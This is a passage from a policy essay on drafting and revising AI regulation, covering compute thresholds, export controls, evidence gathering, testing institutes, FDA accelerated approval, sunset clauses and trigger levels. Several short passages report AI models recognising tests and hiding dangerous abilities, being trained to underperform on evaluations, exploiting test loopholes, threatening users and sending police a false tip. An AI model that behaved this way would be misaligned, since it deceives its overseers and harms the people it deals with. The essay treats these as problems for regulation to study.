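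Some State Department officials shared Welsh's view, but the administration overruled them. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* says this was largely because the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By contrast, The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* defends the lenient reading as the original one. It argues that the parties wanted to stop each other from keeping nuclear weapons in orbit in peacetime, and that the Soviet missiles would stay in their silos until a war began. The lenient reading also protected American plans for nuclear-armed interceptors that would explode in space.

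If that account is right, the treaty did what its drafters wanted. If they instead wanted to prevent nuclear attacks through orbit, it was too narrow. The words "in orbit" could support either result, so the interpretation mattered as much as the drafting.

The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1968. By then the United States was bringing into service a new kind of radar that could detect the missiles, and it had started developing the radar for this purpose years earlier. In the loss model, the radar lowered c, the monthly loss from the gap, while T, the time to correction, kept growing. The two governments agreed on a legal correction only in 1979, when they banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name, as NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* records. The United States never ratified that agreement, although Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty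 (1979)* notes that both sides said they would comply. The agreement also applied only to those two countries. Yaffe's *Opening Statement* (2025), testimony to a US Senate committee, says that China is now developing a fractional orbital system.

### When the measure itself stops working

Both of these rules relied on words. American export controls on supercomputers relied on a number, which seems easier to keep up to date, but they show that updating the number may not be enough. The controls were meant to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 they covered any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion, more than 400 times the original figure.

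By then the measure had failed, because engineers had learned in the late 1990s to link many cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Each machine was below the limit, so anyone could buy the parts, and no limit on single machines could achieve the controls' purpose. The government kept the measure until 2006. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the controls had lost any real connection to their purpose for nearly seven years. Officials often used their power to correct the limit, but they took much longer to replace the measure it was based on.

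### Compute thresholds

Most early attempts to define which AI models a law should cover also counted training operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if developers trained them mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

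*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains the appeal of these thresholds. Training a model requires computation, which developers can estimate beforehand and outsiders can check afterwards, for example from a cloud provider's billing records. Universities and small companies also rarely reach such thresholds, because training runs that large are so expensive.

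There is good evidence that computation tracks capability among models built at about the same time with similar methods. As developers use more computation and data, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly, but its ability to do particular tasks improves less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, for instance, could hardly do arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10²² operations, after which their scores rose sharply.

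The relationship is much weaker over time. Researchers have estimated that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training computation would. At that rate, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls sixteenfold in three years. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations at the start would then take about 6 × 10²⁴, below even the European threshold. Computation also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to train models above the threshold. As a result, the threshold misses some capable models and catches more models that are no longer unusual.

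Some dangerous models need little computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The much lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order was meant to address specialised models, but it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

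Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, go further. They argue that bias, unreliability and misuse arise in models far below any compute threshold, and that a small model in a hospital can do more harm than a huge one that stays in a laboratory. They would regulate according to how people use a model and whether its training data suits that use. This is a strong objection to using compute to measure every kind of risk, but a weaker one to using it to find the few models that might have undiscovered dangerous abilities, because nobody can list the uses of such a model in advance. Frazier and Reddie accept that a threshold can prompt a closer look.

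Companies can also design models to stay below a threshold. Estimates of training computation usually count only the final run of the main training phase. A developer could move work into later fine-tuning, or have the model do more computation each time it answers a question, and get an equally capable model below the threshold. Some of these later improvements raise capability as much as a twentyfold increase in training computation would. The EU narrows this gap by counting all computation used to improve a model before release, but it still doesn't count the computation used to run the model.

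The American controls on AI chips show how fast a company can respond to a rule. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall within the limits and sold them there as the A800 and H800. The department restricted those too in October 2023. The new rule took effect less than a week after it was announced, so almost all of the delay came before the announcement. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the department would control any further redesign "the very next day", though it had taken a year to restrict the first ones.

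### The two tests in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. A state body could have updated the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. Winter and Bullock think the legislators probably added the cost test to reassure start-ups that the bill would apply only to very large businesses.

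Lowering the cost test would probably not have been enough to cover DeepSeek's R1. The final training run of its underlying model cost less than $6 million. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to develop and used only about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, so a $6 million run almost certainly fell far short of the computation test too. To cover R1, California would have had to lower both thresholds so far that the law also covered many of the smaller companies the cost test was meant to protect.

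Missing R1 would have been a failure only if R1 could cause critical harm, since the bill was about models that could. A cheap model can rival the best ones on reasoning tests without being able to cause such harm. If that was true of R1, the rule would have been right to leave it out, but only by luck, because a cost of $6 million is very weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

### Choosing how to draft the rule

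A drafter can make the proxy easier to correct, or rely on it less:

| Drafting choice | What speaks for it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the statute | Everyone can read it, and elected legislators answer for it | It ages, and only a new act can change it |
| A number that a regulator sets | The regulator can update it faster | Voters have less control, and companies cannot be sure who will be covered next year |
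| A definition by company | A large developer stays covered when it builds a cheap model | It can miss a small company with a dangerous model |
| A duty to manage risk | The law need not change when safety methods do | It is hard to say when a company has done enough |
| A stated purpose | Courts and officials know what the proxy is for | It settles little if the text is clear or the purposes conflict |

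Winter and Bullock prefer a number that a regulator sets. They accept that this gives unelected officials power over an important technology, and they would limit that power and have elected officials supervise it. Some writers have suggested a number that adjusts automatically, much as a pension adjusts for inflation. A law could refer to, say, 10²⁵ operations "at 2023 efficiency". But there is no agreed way to measure efficiency, so someone would still have to decide each year what the phrase meant.

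Defining the law's scope by company avoids a problem that has already appeared in Europe. The AI Act applies to models, and it is often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has made a new one with its own duties. A law that covers companies doesn't depend on the answer. It still needs a proxy for which companies matter, such as total spending on AI research, and that number can also become outdated.

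A duty to manage risk, which scholars call management-based regulation, requires a company to control certain dangers but lets it choose how. It suits a field where good practice changes quickly. For example, such a duty would have needed no amendment when researchers changed their minds about putting safety research into training data. However, a regulator has to judge each company's choices, which takes more skill than checking a number.

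A stated purpose takes almost no effort to write, and it reminds officials that the number is only a stand-in. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends including one, with an instruction to interpret every provision in light of it, but says there is little evidence on how well this works. The two historical cases suggest that a stated purpose can help but has limits. The Outer Space Treaty would have answered Welsh's question if it had said whether the parties feared weapons parked in orbit or any nuclear attack through space. In the Rio case, the court found the text clear, and the purpose it identified favoured Diamond.

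### The case for simple, fixed rules

Schauer's example of a good proxy is a speed limit. Its purpose is safe driving, but legislators write "55 miles per hour" instead of "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, so the limit is both over- and under-inclusive. It is still the better rule in many cases, because drivers know what to do and the police can enforce it without arguing about what is safe.

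The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lacks such a line. It makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization". Prosecutors used the phrase to charge people who had merely broken a website's terms of service or used an employer's network for personal reasons, and courts took years to narrow its meaning.

With a compute threshold, developers know in advance which duties will apply, because they decide how much computation to use before they start training. Testing models for dangerous abilities serves the rule's purpose more directly, but the results arrive after the developer has paid to train the model, two evaluators may disagree, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using computation as a first filter and testing the models above the threshold.

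Compute thresholds go out of date faster than speed limits. A crash at 55 does about as much damage from one year to the next, so a highway authority can keep the same limit for decades. The capability that a given amount of compute can produce changes every year. If algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate and a legislature takes 18 months to replace a threshold, the compute needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of four before the new one applies.

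A rule can be simple without being permanent. Companies need to know which threshold applies to them, and a regulator can give them that certainty while changing the threshold for later models, for example by applying the one in force on the day training begins. The history of supercomputer controls suggests that whoever may change the threshold should also be able to replace the measure it is based on, or at least to cover a dangerous model that falls below it.

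## Collecting the evidence that revision depends on

A regulator with the power to replace a threshold will leave it in place until someone shows that it has stopped working. In the earlier example, noticing the error took 18 of the 36 months needed to correct it. If the rule has a 0.6 chance of being wrong and a wrong rule causes a loss of 10 a month, reporting that shortens those 18 months to 6 would reduce the expected loss by 0.6 × 10 × 12 = 72. If a wrong rule caused a loss of only 0.1 a month, the same reporting would reduce the expected loss by less than 1. A government should therefore first collect evidence where errors cause large losses.

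A reviewer has to learn several things about AI, and they come from different places:

| What the reviewer has to learn | Where the answer usually comes from |
|---|---|
| Which powerful models exist, including unreleased ones | Confidential reports to government |
| What a model is able to do | Model evaluations |
| What harm it causes in real use | Incident reports and investigations |
| Whether a company does what it promised | Published disclosures, checked by outside auditors |
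| What a company is hiding | Whistleblowers |
| What the rule costs | Companies' own figures, which they have reason to inflate |

### How each channel works and fails

Companies already publish test results and descriptions of intended use for many of their models, which takes mainly staff time, but they choose what to include. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. A duty to publish existing documents may lead companies to record less, because lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. The duty therefore has to cover writing the documents as well as publishing them.

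A government can ask in confidence for facts that are too sensitive to publish, such as weaknesses in a company's security. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Such reports take little effort to write, but the government needs experts who can judge their quality. IFP, an American think tank, finds that briefings to federal policymakers are infrequent and usually "high-level and sanitized". Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether officials acted on what they learned.

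Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Their main weakness is that the company usually decides what counts as an incident and may not notice one for months. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. News coverage can reveal some incidents that companies miss or don't count. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) treats this coverage as an early warning rather than a measure of harm, because journalists' attention moves from topic to topic. Even an accurate count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used the system, since reports can double because use doubled.

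Aviation has partly overcome people's reluctance to report mistakes. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A separate agency investigates accidents, and because it cannot regulate or fine anyone, people find it easier to talk to its investigators. The drawback of this arrangement is that some people escape punishment.

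Only evaluations can reveal a dangerous ability before a model reaches the public, and they are expensive. IFP estimates that the American government would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to monitor AI and run the tests. Much of that money would pay for people. Evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Checking only the final result, such as whether an AI agent booked a flight, can miss a serious mistake along the way, the researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press.

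Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes a clean result less informative. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a test detects the ability nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If the model often recognises the test and hides the ability, so that the test detects it only four times out of ten, a positive result is just as convincing, but a clean result lowers the chance only to about 20 percent.

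Outside auditors can check a company's procedures and security as well as its models. However, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that the large AI companies can limit their evaluators' access or dispense with them altogether. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this control matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors became more truthful and the factories polluted less.

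In September 2026, American AI companies promised to work with outside auditors under an agreement with the White House that President Trump called morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies are to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. If the companies choose and pay the auditors themselves, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

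Whistleblowers can expose what a company has deliberately left out of every other channel. They cost the government little, but they may lose their careers, so the law has to protect them from retaliation and from contracts that forbid them to speak. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct leaves out people who report dangers that are still legal. One employee may know only some of the facts or misjudge them. A regulator should therefore treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to investigate, and it needs the power to demand the documents that would show whether the report is right.

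### The American and British testing bodies

Both governments have a body that tests advanced models, but neither can force companies to cooperate. The American one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models and opposes burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. According to NIST,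 it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for 2026, and a loan from a government technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, which is close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre.

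More money would not solve all of the centre's problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Senator Budd, a Republican, raised reports of the ban that month in a letter to two White House officials (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). In April, the White House had removed one director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. By November the centre still had no permanent head, and the Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre influence and funding, while critics fear officials will soften its findings. The centre seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the government restricted their export in 2026, but Transformer found little sign that the results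 affected the decision.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar task. A minister told Parliament in 2025 that it exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 models and has access agreements with the major developers. Transformer put the institute's funding in July 2026 at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a pledge of another £120 million in October.

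The British institute also lacks regulatory powers, but its findings reach decision-makers more easily. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter warning him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Parliament has had more difficulty reaching the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

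### The evidence dilemma

Even a well-funded tester may not produce answers in time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

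AI governance faces a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments that wait learn more about a technology but find it harder to control. With AI, though, waiting may bring less knowledge than Collingridge expected. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because more models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If that continues, a government that only waits could lose control without learning much.

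Several companies faced the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They treated the lack of reassuring evidence as a reason to act and released the models with additional safeguards, but they did so voluntarily and chose the safeguards themselves.

### Why the available evidence is biased

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence is skewed as well as slow. Researchers study what they can measure, so they have done more to remove openly hostile statements about social groups from language models than to remove subtle associations. Many researchers also work for, or take money from, the companies that regulation would affect. And a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. Casper and colleagues compare this with the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights made its managers too confident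 before the tenth killed its crew. But engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and had warned against the launch, so the example illustrates ignored evidence at least as clearly as missing evidence.

People can also demand more evidence as a way to postpone action. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and they find similar language in recent debates about AI. The resemblance shows that people can abuse the demand for more evidence, but that demand could still be justified for AI.

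The solution Casper and colleagues propose depends on separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, much as a food law may either ban an ingredient or require a label. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because rules that make companies document and report their work give governments the information they lack.

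They propose fifteen measures:

- Governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would register their most advanced systems with a public body.
- Developers would document each system's basic features, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, effects after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
- Independent experts would assess the risks, and developers would report serious incidents.
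- The public would see a redacted version of the documents, regulators would see all of them, and courts could compare a defendant's with those of its competitors.
- The law would protect whistleblowers and require labels on AI-generated content.

In February 2025 they checked which of these measures seven jurisdictions had adopted. Counting their marks gives this result:

| Jurisdiction | Full | Partial or proposed | None |
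|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

No jurisdiction let courts compare companies' documents in the way suggested. The scores for Brazil and Canada are too generous. Brazil's marks came from a bill that only its Senate had passed, and Canada's four partial marks came from a bill that had lapsed a month earlier. The table also leaves out American state laws and doesn't measure quality. Britain scores 1 out of 15 because it relies on voluntary cooperation, yet its institute tests more openly than the American centre does.

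### The case for requiring evidence first

Those who want evidence before regulation worry that a rule will impose burdens immediately but may never bring benefits. Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should first establish the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A rule that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions achieves little if people can already find the same instructions with a search engine. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor add that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, so someone could choose a number that justifies almost any restriction.

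*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) is less demanding. It would require strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and it also calls for incident reporting, evaluation and a registry. Casper and colleagues criticise the paper for not saying what regulators should do about any of these, and for omitting the industry posts of five of its seventeen authors. Both complaints are fair. Still, both groups want more information now and accept that a burdensome restriction needs better support than a reporting duty.

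They still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. That is plausible for registering a model, but less so for an independent risk assessment, which requires scarce experts and may burden small developers most. Labelling AI-generated content changes the product itself, so requiring it is closer to a substantive rule. A legislature could start by requiring registration and incident reports from the largest developers, then add the more burdensome duties where those reports indicate a problem.

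Marginal risk is a sensible test for harms that people can observe and repair, but it works badly for irreversible ones. For those, the regulator has to decide what a developer must show before going ahead and what the developer must still prove afterwards.

### Medicines approved before the proof is complete

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a medicine for a serious illness on the basis of a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out properly.

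Accelerated approval has given patients early access to important drugs, including early treatments for HIV, but the promised evidence has often been late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, found that 104 of the 278 approvals granted by then still had unfinished trials. In 35 of those 104, at least one trial had missed its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials.

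The results have been mixed even where companies finished the work. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Only 20 (43 percent) had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had still given 29 a regular approval, often because the drug had improved another surrogate measure. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved.

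A drug can stay approved for a use even after a trial fails to confirm that it works. Gyawali and colleagues (2021), in the BMJ, found 18 uses of cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials had missed their main goal. Companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11, the FDA had revoked one, and six remained on the label. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long withdrawal could take when a company resisted. The FDA approved it in 2011, and a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020 and completed it in April 2023, four years after the trial result and twelve years after approval.

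Approval contributes to the delay. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, few patients want to join a trial in which they may receive something else, and a company already earning money from the drug has little reason to hurry. Congress changed these incentives in December 2022. The FDA can now require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug, and it must set conditions such as a target date for completion. Companies must report progress about every six months, and they break the law if they don't pursue the trial diligently. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw approval.

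Studies of AI models would need a shorter timetable than drug trials. A drug stays the same for decades, so a five-year trial is still useful when it ends. A developer may replace an AI model within months. A duty to study a model after release should therefore also cover its successors, because otherwise the developer could escape the study by retiring the model.

### Adaptive management

Environmental agencies have tried to learn from their decisions more systematically through adaptive management, which the ecologist C.S. Holling and colleagues developed in the 1970s. Managers treat each policy as an experiment. They write down competing explanations of how an ecosystem works and predict what should happen if each is correct. They then act, monitor the results, and change the policy to fit the explanation that best predicted them. A promise to adjust later is not enough, because managers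 need the predictions to interpret the results.

Far more people recommend adaptive management than practise it. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 separate projects, and published monitoring data supported just 13 of them, or 24 percent. Even these 13 varied greatly in whether they had an explicit model, continued to monitor or compared alternative policies. The review may undercount, since an agency can monitor a river for years without publishing in a scientific journal. But Carl Walters, who helped to develop the method, reached a similar conclusion in 2007 about more than 100 attempts to use it. He found that most had never started an experiment, and blamed a lack of money for monitoring, officials' reluctance to admit uncertainty,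 and too few people willing to lead the work. American courts have rejected some plans that promised adjustments without specifying what would trigger them.

Duck hunting regulation is one of the successes. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used several competing models of how hunting affects the number of mallards. Each model predicts the next year's population. The Service compares the predictions with an annual survey and gives more weight to the models that did better when it chooses the next season's limits. The survey already existed and had regular funding. The decision also has to be made every year, because federal law keeps the season closed until the government opens it. Hunters would lose most from a missed decision, so they have a reason to support the survey. Ducks are easier to count than AI risks, but most of the failed projects also lacked regular funding for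 monitoring, a scheduled decision that depended on it, and a group with a reason to support it.

The legislature could fund AI evaluations through a fee on large developers, so that the money did not depend on each year's budget, and have the regulator choose the auditors. When the regulator allowed a limited release, it could name the study it wanted and the date the results were due. A developer that missed the date would be barred from adding users until it delivered the results. This penalty should depend on whether the results arrived, not on whether they were favorable, or developers would have another reason to hide bad ones. It should also be mild enough that the regulator would be willing to impose it. Withdrawing a system that hospitals depend on may be so disruptive that the regulator never does it, while a freeze on new users does not harm existing ones.

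The consequence of missing evidence has to fall on whoever failed to produce it. If a rule lapsed whenever data were missing, companies that disliked the rule could end it by withholding their data. If the rule stayed in force, a regulator that didn't want to reopen the question could neglect its own studies. The law could instead require a regulator that misses its deadline to explain the delay to the legislature and hand the study to an independent body with the money to finish it.

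## Setting review dates, expiry dates and triggers

Good evidence changes nothing unless someone has to act on it. Officials have other work, and reopening a settled rule annoys people who have already adapted to it. Lawmakers can force the question in four ways:

| Device | Who must act | If nobody acts | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause: someone must re-examine the rule by a set date | The reviewer, then whoever can change the rule | The old rule stays | Missed change |
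| Sunset clause: the rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The legislature | The rule disappears | Loss of a good rule |
| Measured trigger: a measurement above a set level starts a review or brings a rule into force | Whoever measures, and whoever declares that the level has been reached | Nothing happens | Needless change after a false alarm, or missed change if nobody measures |
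| If-then commitment: someone promises a stated measure if a stated trigger occurs | Whoever made the promise | The activity continues and the promise is broken | Needless or unsuitable change, because people chose the measure years earlier |

A review clause is the least demanding option because it requires someone to re-examine the rule but usually doesn't require anyone to change it. Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless legislators renew it, so delay no longer helps keep it in place. Its opponents only have to block renewal, rather than win the majority needed to repeal an ordinary law.

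The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms. Whether the lapse was good depends on one's view of surveillance.

The choice between a review clause and a sunset clause therefore depends on whether, in a deadlock, keeping a wrong rule would do more harm than losing a right one. Suppose a rule has a 0.6 probability of being wrong, and a wrong rule does 10 units of harm a month. Under a review clause the rule stays in place, and the expected harm is 6 units a month. Under a sunset clause it lapses. If a right rule would have prevented 10 units of harm a month, the expected harm from the lapse is 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, so the sunset clause is better. If it would have prevented 50 units, the expected harm is 20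 units, and the review clause is better. Sunset clauses are a poor fit for rules that guard against irreparable harm.

Dates are easy to enforce because nobody can dispute that a date has arrived, but a lot can happen in AI between dates. A trigger based on a measurement follows events more closely, as long as someone pays for the measurements. A law can combine the two by requiring a review whenever the measurement reaches a certain level, and at least every two years.

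### How often scheduled reviews take place

Governments promise reviews much more often than they carry them out. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American federal programmes that both reopened old rules and gathered new evidence for the purpose. They collected 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that anything had happened, or because the changes were minor. The excluded initiatives included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

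They also excluded agencies that changed rules without learning anything new, and agencies that learned something but left their rules as they were. For instance, the highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result. Five of the 32 initiatives remained, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

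The survey was exploratory and relied partly on informal enquiries, so it may have missed some reviews. Still, the wider history is discouraging. Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton all told agencies to re-examine their existing rules, and only Bush's 1992 effort left a public account of the results.

The air pollution programme shows what a working review clause can achieve. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards every five years. The EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. But it has completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. It also changed what it measured for airborne particles. The first standard covered total suspended particles, including visible black smoke. Studies then linked the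 worst health effects to smaller particles, so the EPA moved to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. The officials who ran the supercomputer controls took years to change their measure in this way.

Congress had set a deadline that outsiders could enforce in court and had paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted such a system for its own rules. Officials said they could barely afford to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. Scientists used to review the human nutrition standards about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995, they could do so only when they found sponsors for a particular review.

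American states tried sunset clauses on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them, and 36 states had such laws by 1981. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and most agencies survived them. Texas kept its law and gave the reviews to a permanent commission with its own staff. Since 1977 the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more.

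The European Court of Auditors found a different weakness when it examined the EU's system in 2018. Review clauses were common in EU law, but the EU's institutions had no shared guidelines for writing them, and it was often unclear what the Commission had to produce and by when. The AI Act also has several review clauses. A clause is easier to enforce if it specifies the reviewer, the date and the question the reviewer has to answer.

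### How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger has to fire before the danger arrives, because people need time to decide on a response and put it into effect. If a dangerous capability grows at a steady rate, the right level for the trigger is

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a capability doubles every 6 months, and deciding on a response and implementing it takes 18 months. The capability will double three times in that time, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every 3 months, it will double six times, and the trigger must be set at one sixty-fourth.

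Measurement takes time as well. If test results describe the capability as it was six months ago, those six months count as part of the lead time:

| Doubling time | 6 months' lead time | 18 months' lead time | 18 months plus a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 3 months | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 |

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but AI developers release models one at a time. Suppose a developer releases a model once a year, each four times as capable as the last. The average growth rate is still one doubling every 6 months, so the formula puts the trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level. But this year's model might come in just below one eighth. Next year's would be just below one half, which sets off the trigger. The one after that would be almost twice the dangerous level, and it would arrive 12 months after the trigger, while the response takes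 18. Lowering the trigger to one sixteenth solves the problem, because the model released 12 months after the trigger would still be just below the dangerous level.

A low trigger can bring a rule into force too early, since the trend may slow down after the trigger fires. Suppose a rule takes 18 months to come into force, and the regulator does not know whether the capability will double every 3 months or every 6. A trigger at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level brings the rule into force on time if growth is fast, but 18 months too early if growth is slow. A trigger at one eighth is on time if growth is slow, but leaves people unprotected for 9 months if growth is fast. If a month without a needed rule does ten times as much harm as a month with an unnecessary one, being 9 months late does five times as much harm as being 18 months early. The lower trigger is then better whenever the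 chance of fast growth is above one in six.

All of this requires a scale proportional to danger, which few AI tests provide. A model that scores 10 percent on a test of laboratory skills is not necessarily one eighth as dangerous as a model that scores 80 percent. Scores can also stay near zero and then rise sharply, as GPT-3's did in arithmetic. A regulator may do better to choose an easier task that models usually master well before the dangerous one, and to check that new models still master the two tasks in that order.

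### London's flood defences

Flood planners have worked with triggers and long lead times for decades. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined two earlier planning methods into one. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, came out a year before their paper but has most of the same parts, so it can illustrate each step:

1. The planners define success and list the main uncertainties. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river, protects central London from a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The Environment Agency, which runs it, wants to close it no more than 50 times a year on average, to leave enough time for maintenance.
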